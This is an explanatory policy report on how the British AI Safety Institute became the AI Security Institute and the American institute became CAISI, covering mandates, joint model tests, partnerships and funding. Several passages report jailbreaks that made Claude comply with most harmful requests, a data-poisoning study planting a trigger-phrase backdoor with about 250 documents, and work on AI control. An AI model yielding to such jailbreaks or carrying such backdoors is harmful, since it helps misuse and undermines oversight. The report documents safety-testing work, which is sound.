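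DSIT's 2023 definitions make the later change of name harder to interpret. It defined "AI safety" as preventing almost any kind of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, to one person or to all of humanity. "AI security" meant only protecting AI systems themselves from attack, such as attempts to steal a model. Under these definitions, a terrorist using a chatbot to plan an attack was a safety problem. The founding paper put both safety and security in scope, so the institute could do a great deal of national security work under the name "AI Safety Institute".

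### The American order and the American institute

On 30 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI. The order dealt with civil rights, privacy and the effects of AI on workers, among other things. For its main demand on developers of frontier models, Biden used a defence law from the Korean War, the Defense Production Act. Companies had to tell the government when they trained models above a very high threshold of computing power (10²⁶ operations) and share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model gave three examples of what such a model might do: help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control.

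The Commerce Department set up US AISI at NIST soon afterwards, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that it would work "in lockstep" with the British institute. The order required companies to report their own test results but not to let US AISI test their models, so the institute needed their consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it evaluate their models before and after release.

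Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the agreements with the two companies did not depend on the order.

### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

Executive Order 14110 also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out. Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. It made US AISI the government's main contact for companies developing AI and put the institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without human direction. Where appropriate, they would also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

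The memorandum gave classified testing to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had the same time to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The split makes practical sense because a tester has to know the correct answer to judge a model's advice on building a bomb, and much of that information is classified. A civilian tester at NIST might not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one.

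Nobody yet had a full system for classified biological and chemical tests. Biden gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and US AISI 210 days to draw up a plan. He asked them to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons work, a problem American biodefence had faced in 2001.

Under the plan, security agencies would do the secret work, while US AISI, a civilian body, would coordinate the agencies and deal with the companies. Other agencies had to send US AISI their test results within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously endanger the public, US AISI would tell the developer. In November it set up and chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, through which it worked with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government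 Taskforce*).

Every deadline for this testing fell after Biden left office. The earliest was in late February 2025, and US AISI's first annual report was not due until July. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of what the Biden administration wanted, but it can't show how well the arrangement would have worked.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes had already begun to cooperate on testing. In June 2024 AISI tested an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with US AISI. One critic, in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that AISI had received only the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable because testers who can't turn off a model's safeguards may miss abilities that users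 later find.

In the autumn both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. These exercises were not fully joint. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes ran separate sets of tests on Claude in parallel. They compared methods and findings, and gave each company initial results before its model's release.

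US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 in only the first three. In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent, with a task and tools such as a command line. The model proposed a command, the testers' software ran it on an isolated virtual machine, and the model received the result and chose its next step. This continued until it finished the task or ran out of steps.

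The hacking tests were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from competitions for human hackers. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private so that the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Its experts graded the challenges by the skill a person would need. An "apprentice" task was meant to suit someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

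The table gives the main scores, followed in brackets by the best score among the other models tested at the time. In the hacking rows, a task counts as solved if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking, technical non-expert level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
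| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model seemed capable of skilled hacking on its own. Claude failed every AISI challenge above apprentice level in the first exercise, and hints did not always help. In one apprentice task, AISI's testers told it how to exploit a flaw and gave it part of the code, but it still could not write a working attack. The clearest advance was o1's performance on Cybench, where it solved every challenge that any other model had solved and three more, all in cryptography.

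These numbers are an unreliable baseline. The o1 report gives that model's apprentice score as 46 percent in the summary and 36 percent in the detailed results, a difference of about one task out of 13. Claude's scores also changed between the two exercises, although the model was the same. After the institutes slightly altered the tasks and settings, its apprentice score rose from 36 to 46 percent and its machine-learning score fell from 57 to 49 percent. A later model would need to beat these scores by well over ten points for anyone to be confident that it was more capable.

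In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work and compared the models with human experts. With software tools, Claude did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, about as well on reading tables, and clearly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. The o1 model did about as well as the experts on tables and seemed weaker elsewhere, although it matched them on cloning when the testers took its most common answer from 20 attempts. When US AISI rewrote some of the sequence questions without multiple-choice answers, the models' scores generally fell, which suggests that they had partly been eliminating wrong options. The tests did not measure uplift, because no one tried to do laboratory work with a model's help. The questions also avoided direct knowledge of biological weapons.

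The safeguard results for Claude were the most worrying. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had developed for the previous version of Claude. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied with 78 percent of the requests on the first attempt and 98 percent at least once in five attempts. When Claude was acting as an agent, a different prompt raised the rate at which it agreed to harmful tasks from 13 to 84 percent. US AISI also got Claude to answer most harmful requests using variants of public jailbreaks. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

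Security and law-enforcement bodies helped with these tests. The Home Office suggested questions for AISI's private set of 115 requests for help with crime, months before the two formed a joint team on criminal misuse. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian agency that helps protect American networks, read the records of o1's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model could do in practice.

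The institutes had only brief access to the models and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so they expected users to get better performance from the models than they had. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, and AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. NIST's shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, called the findings "preliminary".

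They still published detailed reports, each more than 30 pages long, with results for individual tasks, descriptions of the methods and lists of known problems. But the Claude report came out four weeks after the model, too late to help the public decide whether to use the model at launch. AISI also withheld its biology results for both models, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time". Some secrecy about dangerous abilities was therefore already normal at AISI before it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name.

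### What the founding documents promised

Britain's commitment on societal harms was fairly firm. DSIT made these harms one of the UK AI Safety Institute's four areas of testing and planned to test for them before and after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the models. It also suggested tools for finding bias in training data and a way for academics and the public to report harms. The institute later recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

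The American promise gave officials more discretion. US AISI was to test for risks to civil rights "as appropriate", and it had to give developers guidance on societal risks such as harassment and impersonation. Neither joint test covered bias or discrimination, so if a later joint test also omitted them, that alone would not show that a new mandate had removed them. The loss of AISI's societal research or the promised American guidance would be better evidence of that.

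DSIT promised to make AISI's work "available to the world", but said AISI would share specific findings "appropriately" and pass test results to other countries where it could do so safely. Withholding the biology results was consistent with those qualifications. The Biden administration promised the public less. It required US AISI to send the President an annual summary of its test findings, but did not require a public version. The long reports on Claude and o1 went well beyond what the administration required.

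Both plans included cooperation between governments. AISI began with American and Singaporean partners, and hosted the staff behind an international scientific report on AI risks that Bengio led. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with US AISI. That November the US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in the same city. These arrangements were voluntary, so a new government could withdraw without breaking any law.

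## February 2025: Britain's renamed institute and its defence, intelligence and Home Office partners

When Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025, he listed four security partners: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the NCSC, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Home Office. The NCSC and AISI have since published joint work. The other three partnerships are much harder to follow from outside, partly because some of the work is secret and partly because ministers gave little detail about what each partner would do.

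### What Kyle announced

Kyle spoke in Munich three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign an international agreement on AI. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* mentions controversy over signs that the British government was losing interest in AI safety, and dropping "Safety" from the institute's name that week looked like another such sign.

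In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that AI models had first reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attempts to evade its safeguards. He described criminals who had used a live deepfake on a video call to pose as bank officials and steal $25 million. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But he also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that the tests would not be a barrier to market access.

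Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected AISI's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and matched what the public would expect of such a body. He offered no evidence about public expectations. He also pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. That rise is a good reason to test models, but it does little to justify renaming the institute, which had been measuring those abilities under its old name.

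Official accounts differ somewhat on how much would change. The February press release said both that AISI's work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus". Kyle told Parliament in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". But at the end of the year, AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". Most likely, AISI's main testing programmes continued while ministers narrowed its remit, chiefly by ruling out a focus on bias and free speech.

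Loss of control remained a concern after the change, although the press release covered misuse but not the danger from AI systems themselves. Kyle included that danger in the speech, the letter and the statement to Parliament. In all three he cited the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models as well as from the people using them.

Kyle did give AISI one new instruction, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. "While we can't discuss these results publicly," he added in Munich, "we will share them with our allies." The statement to Parliament included the promise to share results with allies but left out the remark about not discussing them publicly. AISI has continued to publish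 results for many models, so Kyle may have meant only the more sensitive tests.

### The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Its site at Porton Down in Wiltshire has some of the few British laboratories equipped to handle nerve agents and the most dangerous pathogens. Its scientists identified the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018. Dstl therefore has security-cleared staff who know which steps in making such weapons are difficult. AISI recruited much of its technical team from AI companies and universities, and few of those recruits are likely to have that knowledge.

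AISI can offer access to new models and skill in drawing out what they can do. Kyle's letter gave the joint subject as "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning abilities useful in both ordinary research and weapons work. A model that can explain why a virus culture keeps dying, for example, could help a vaccine developer or a terrorist. The natural division of labour would be for AISI to get answers from the model and Dstl to judge whether they would work, but neither body has described its procedure in any detail.

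Kyle said in Munich that AISI "will collaborate" with Dstl, but he wrote in the letter that the two already "collaborate closely". Some of the cooperation probably came before the announcement.

The main official accounts of AISI's year don't mention a published joint evaluation with Dstl. Beaumont's review of 2025 lists ten achievements and credits the year's biosecurity testing to work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Dstl has a good reason to keep much of its part secret, since a detailed list of a model's mistakes would help someone correct them. But it could publish the number of models it has assessed without revealing anything sensitive, and outsiders need at least that figure to tell whether its work is a large programme or an occasional consultation.

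### The National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC knows how attackers get into British networks, partly from GCHQ's intelligence and partly from the victims it helps. That knowledge helps AISI judge whether a hacking test resembles a real attack. In return, AISI can warn the NCSC about what new models can do, ideally before criminals find out.

This partnership has left the clearest public record. In September 2025, researchers from the two bodies wrote a joint article on how far companies could adapt bug bounty schemes, which reward outsiders for reporting software flaws, to collect reports of ways to defeat an AI model's safeguards.

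In 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, then a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, tried using frontier models to defend government systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the trial and draws on the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) evaluations of models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* confirms that the institute collaborated on the trial. AISI had also spent two weeks using frontier models to look for wrongly configured settings in its own research platform.

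The Cabinet Office reports that two pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. That total is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a "potential vulnerability" could range from a flaw that exposes a hospital's records to a setting that no attacker could use. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports more than 400 software flaws from a series of internal hackathons run by the coordination centre. He also quotes AI minister Kanishka Narayan as saying that the time to fix known weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. Narayan credited that improvement to a central monitoring service, so it shouldn't count as a result of the AI pilots.

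In October 2026 the government asked the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to work out how Britain should respond when AI agents cause a serious incident. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. The pairing makes sense because the NCSC has spent a decade responding to cyberattacks and AISI has seen agents misbehave in tests. The work had only just begun, and the announcement included no response plan.

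### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) was three months old when Kyle named it as a partner. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, launched it in November 2024 with about £8 million of government money. It links GCHQ and Dstl with universities and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The Digital Insider quotes McFadden as saying that the United States had recently publicly accused a state of using AI to help its hackers for the first time. He was referring to North Korea, which had tried using AI to write malicious software and look for weaknesses.

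LASR studies both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them, so its work fits DSIT's 2023 definition of "AI security" better than most of AISI's. LASR can offer academic specialists and a link to the intelligence agencies, while AISI can offer testing software and access to commercial models.

In his letter, Kyle says only that AISI "works with" LASR and names no project. Beaumont's review doesn't mention LASR at all. The nearest thing to a public result is a 2025 study of data poisoning by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents where an AI company is likely to collect training text, so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. The researchers found that about 250 such documents were enough for both a small model and one more than 20 times larger. This was surprising because many people had assumed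 that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be very hard for a large model. The planted behaviour was only to produce harmless gibberish, and the result may not hold for more dangerous behaviour. The Turing's involvement doesn't show that LASR funded or planned the study.

### The Home Office and the criminal misuse team

The criminal misuse team, the only new unit Kyle created, is part of AISI and works directly with the Home Office on crimes that AI might make easier. He singled out AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and said reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes it, had quadrupled in a year. He did not give the team's size or budget.

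The Home Office oversees policing policy, so it can tell AISI what investigators are seeing and which crimes are growing. It can also help with a legal obstacle to testing. Making a sexual image of a child is a crime in Britain even when a computer generates it, so a researcher can't simply ask a model for one to test its safeguards. Such testing needs a legal exemption or an indirect method. AISI knows how people get around safeguards and can take its findings to the companies that build the models.

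The Home Office had already worked with AISI in 2024, when it suggested questions for the set of criminal requests used in AISI's safeguard tests. In 2025 the cooperation gained a permanent team, and AISI has continued to study criminal misuse. In October 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told the House of Lords that AISI studied it alongside cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous systems.

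Published results are harder to find. Beaumont doesn't mention the team among his ten achievements, and DSIT's summary of AISI's year lists no achievements by it. The team might have passed useful work privately to the police or to AI companies. But fraud and child abuse affect the public directly, and the team could safely publish a good deal of advice about them, so its lack of published results is harder to excuse than Dstl's.

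### The case for involving security bodies

Since 2023 the government has argued that AI companies and universities can't fully test for national security risks because they lack the secret knowledge needed. In a March 2026 answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) put this argument in terms of cooperation, saying that AISI "works with the national security community and government experts".

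The argument is strongest for weapons. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm they had built for the purpose. AI specialists can do this without intelligence or military help, but the people best able to judge whether the chatbot's recipe would work are mostly in defence laboratories. Civilian microbiologists could catch many of the mistakes, but they would know less about turning a culture into a weapon, which the law stops them from practising.

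The argument is weaker for hacking. AISI's own experts graded its 2024 challenges, and private security companies investigate many serious break-ins and know a great deal about how attackers work. The NCSC adds valuable secret intelligence about foreign states' hackers, but a reasonable test of a model's hacking ability doesn't depend on it. The argument has almost no force for loss of control, since the relevant experts work at AI companies, universities and AISI itself.

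Even where the argument succeeds, it supports partnerships with security bodies, but not a new name or a narrower remit. The director of GCHQ was already advising AISI's predecessor taskforce in 2023, when its remit still included societal harms.

### The partnerships in 2026

Beaumont writes that by the end of 2025 AISI had also run "multiple exercises and briefings with national security partners" and others in government, to help them plan for new AI abilities and coordinate in a crisis. He doesn't name the partners, though he quotes the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on the need to think about the future of national defence.

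DSIT still didn't treat AISI mainly as a defence body. Its annual report for 2025 to 2026 (DSIT, 2026) placed the institute under an objective called "technology you can trust", alongside online safety for children. The only performance measure for that objective was the share of adults who had come across potentially harmful material online, which doesn't measure AISI's work. The report called AISI the world's leading government body for "AI safety and security research", keeping the word "safety" that the institute had dropped from its name. Its main evidence of progress was the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of tests. The passage on AISI's performance mentioned no security partner.

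Eight days after that report came out, the Prime Minister broke up DSIT. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and cybersecurity policy moved to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that the split raised the question of whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated, given how closely AISI and the NCSC depend on each other.

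The October 2026 announcements eased that worry a little. The Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the digital department issued them jointly, and Narayan said he, the cyber minister and the security minister would together lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Muncaster's report on the plans covers the NCSC's part but doesn't mention Dstl or LASR. The government had also tied AISI more closely to the Prime Minister. In September it appointed Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

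### Money and staff

AISI's funding has been generous and fairly steady. Its predecessor started with £100 million in 2023. In its June 2025 Spending Review, the government gave AISI another £240 million from a research budget covering the four years from April 2026. Spread evenly, that is £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million AISI reports as its annual funding. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts total government backing at £360 million and says the American institute would receive about $10 million in 2026.

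The new name didn't bring a surge in funding like the one American biodefence received after the anthrax letters. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the £240 million as part of the £2 billion set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for economic growth through AI, so it didn't come from a defence or intelligence budget. The security mandate may have helped AISI keep its money while other departments faced cuts, but ministers were also telling the Treasury that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it. It's hard to say which argument mattered more.

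AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had more than 30 technical staff a few months later. DSIT counted more than 100 in its 2026 report, and in October Narayan still cited "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The technical team's growth began before the renaming, and these figures don't show how much of it came afterwards.

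AISI also funds outside research. Soon after it was renamed, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 for work on subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

AISI's change of director brought it closer to the intelligence agencies than its renaming did. In autumn 2025 Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis. Ilott had been promoted to interim head of AI policy at DSIT, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, so he doesn't seem to have been forced out. Having a director from GCHQ probably makes it easier for AISI to share secrets with the agencies, though he may also be more comfortable with secrecy.

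### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, objected on the day of the announcement. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), saw the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. Several large AI companies had recently announced military work. Khlaaf argued that their models were unfit for it because attackers can exploit flaws in the models and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these dangers, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give the models official approval before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

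AISI's published work gives little sign of a move into military AI. The ten achievements in Beaumont's review include a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, a benchmark for early signs that models can copy themselves, and free testing software that companies and academics also use. None is a test of a weapon or battlefield system. The pilots on government networks used frontier models for a security task, but the task was defensive and the systems belonged to public services.

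This evidence is limited because classified work for the Ministry of Defence wouldn't appear in an annual review. Ministers have also linked the two subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence*, another answer from March 2026, Narayan (2026) said that the government's national security plans for AI would support "AI-enabled defence and security capabilities", and that AISI's work complemented those plans. Khlaaf was therefore broadly right about the government's direction, but it is unknown whether AISI itself has tested models for military use.

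The charge of superficial scrutiny looks weak for the tests that are public. In 2025 AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to look for ways around their biological safeguards and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new jailbreaks that worked on almost any request. It also recorded 62,000 successful attacks on AI agents in work with Gray Swan, a security company. AISI would probably not have publicised these numbers if it had wanted to make the industry look safe.

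Khlaaf's point about independence is much stronger. The press release that announced the Security Institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how Claude could improve public services, while AISI was testing Claude for dangers. Britain later signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Cohere, and Beaumont notes that all of them include commitments to work with AISI. In effect, the government negotiates its testers' access in the same deals that promote the companies' products. The July 2026 reorganisation brought testing and promotion closer still by making the Cabinet Office responsible both for AISI and for getting civil servants to use more AI.

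AISI has no legal right to see new models, and it can't simply leave these arrangements unless Parliament gives it one. Dropping the Dstl partnership would not solve this problem, which AISI already had when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

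## 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US AI Safety Institute had a much harder start to 2025 than its British counterpart. Within six weeks of President Trump taking office, he had revoked the executive order behind the institute, its director had left, and the press had reported that most of its staff were about to lose their jobs. The institute survived, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new list of tasks. He kept most of the security testing, left out civil rights, and added several duties related to foreign competition.

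### How close the institute came to closing

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. Its stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation, and it mentioned AI only in the list of revoked orders. Trump also told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. That put the October 2024 memorandum, which set out the institute's testing duties, at risk from the first day, though Trump left it in place for more than sixteen months.

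Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. She wrote that its future was "bright", but Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the administration's plans for it were unclear.

Two weeks later, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) called the institute "gutted" and reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported instead that officials had not settled the number and that the institute's staff "could" be among those dismissed. The plan was to cut employees still on probation, usually people in their first year or two. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) pointed out that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

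In the end, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, about 15 percent of the number Axios had reported. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices handling semiconductor subsidies, and none were technical staff.

Closure was a real possibility, but there is little sign that anyone in the administration had decided to close the institute. The government was cutting probationary workers across many agencies, and NIST's semiconductor offices stood to lose more than half their staff under the same plan. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted AI standards with the same light touch as NIST's cybersecurity standards. If the institute had lost its staff that February, it would probably have been a side effect of a crude rule about new employees.

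The institute received its security mandate in June, so the mandate can't have saved it in March. Security arguments may still have helped, since campaigners were making them forcefully. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the cuts would leave the country less able to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. But NIST spared its technical staff in general, not just those working on AI, which suggests a broader reluctance to lose scientists.

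### Lutnick's tasks and the old mandate

In his statement of 3 June 2025, Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had described the old institute's duties in much more detail.

CAISI would be the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. In March, OpenAI had proposed a similar role for the institute, as a single "front door" for companies. But Biden had already made the institute the industry's main contact, so this role is weak evidence that Lutnick was rewriting the mandate to suit the industry.

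CAISI would also make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to focus these evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three were on Biden's list, which also included "system autonomy". Lutnick didn't define "demonstrable", but it most naturally means a risk that testers can show in an existing model, rather than one researchers predict for later models. In mid-2025 it was easy to show that a model could find a software flaw and much harder to show that one might escape its operators. The words "such as" allow for other risks, though, and loss of control would arguably qualify after the incidents of summer 2026.

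The Biden administration had told the institute to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release, including for the ability to carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. Lutnick set no number or deadline and did not say that tests should come before release. This seems to have made little practical difference, because the agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 covered testing before release.

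Two of the six tasks concerned foreign AI. The first was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. The second was to look for security flaws, including backdoors, and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. Biden had given his economic advisers a job similar to the first, assessing the American industry's competitive advantage. A technical testing body can measure how well a Chinese model writes code, but judging which country is ahead also requires knowledge of chips, investment and sales, which are further from its expertise.

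The remaining tasks were to write security guidelines with the rest of NIST, coordinate with defence and intelligence agencies, and oppose foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick also wanted CAISI to help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Biden had also wanted the United States to lead, but through shared rules and cooperation with allies.

| Task | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Result |
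|---|---|---|---|
| Main contact for AI companies | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Coordination with security agencies | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Tests of what models can do autonomously | Yes | Not mentioned | Removed |
| Tests for discrimination, privacy and free expression | "As appropriate" | Not mentioned | Removed |
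| Guidance on societal risks such as harassment | Yes | Not mentioned | Removed |
| Yearly report to the President | Yes | Not mentioned | Removed |
| Assessment of adversaries' AI and of foreign adoption | No | Yes | Added |
| Opposition to foreign regulation | No | Yes | Added |

Lutnick issued a statement but did not cancel the memorandum, so "removed" is slightly too strong. For the next year CAISI formally had two sets of instructions, and the older set still included testing for autonomy and, where appropriate, for discrimination, but in practice an agency is likely to follow the Secretary it answers to.

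The change of government explains the loss of the civil-rights tests much better than the national security framing does. Trump was openly hostile to diversity programmes from his first day. Biden's document was itself a national security memorandum, yet it put those tests in the same paragraph as tests for hacking and chemical weapons. The institute's new duties on foreign competition fit a security agenda better, though they are as much about trade as about defence.

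### What the AI Action Plan added

On 23 July 2025 the White House published a national AI strategy that gave CAISI a part in more than a dozen projects. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists them under several headings. CAISI's main jobs were to:

- lead tests of frontier models for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, together with the developers and expert agencies;
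- examine adversaries' systems for security flaws, and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points;
- help the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, with a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack;
- publish guidelines to help federal agencies test the AI they use, and host at least two meetings a year on evaluation methods;
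- help AI companies protect their work from hackers and insiders, and help set standards for high-security data centres;
- help government and industry prepare for AI incidents.

The plan's case for testing American models rested on competition. American companies were ahead, so foreign adversaries were likely to have later whatever dangerous abilities American models had now. This gives a government that dislikes regulation a reason to examine its own industry's products closely, but a weaker reason to examine harms unrelated to adversaries.

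The DARPA programme is the most surprising item because it brought CAISI closer to working on loss of control, which Lutnick had left out in June. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, and control research tries to keep a model within limits even if it misbehaves. The White House wanted both because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where mistakes can kill people. Researchers worried about AI escaping human control would want much of the same work, so the security framing widened CAISI's remit a little.

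These were all recommendations, with no budgets and few dates, and CAISI was to receive only about $10 million for 2026. But the plan did affect CAISI's dealings with companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the plan.

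### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is the clearest example of security work that outlasted the change of government. US AISI announced it on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. The founding members included the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

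The taskforce let the institute draw on the other agencies' specialist knowledge. Members would work together to develop tests, assess risks and try to provoke dangerous behaviour from models. Their subjects included nuclear and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories taking part, said members could help determine before models were released "what risks, if any," they might present to the public (PNNL, 2024).

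TRAINS survived the staff cuts, the loss of the institute's director and the renaming. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the original departments as members, with CAISI as chair. By 4 May 2026, when NIST updated its original announcement of the taskforce, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST didn't name the newcomers, and some of the apparent growth may come from counting agencies separately from their parent departments.

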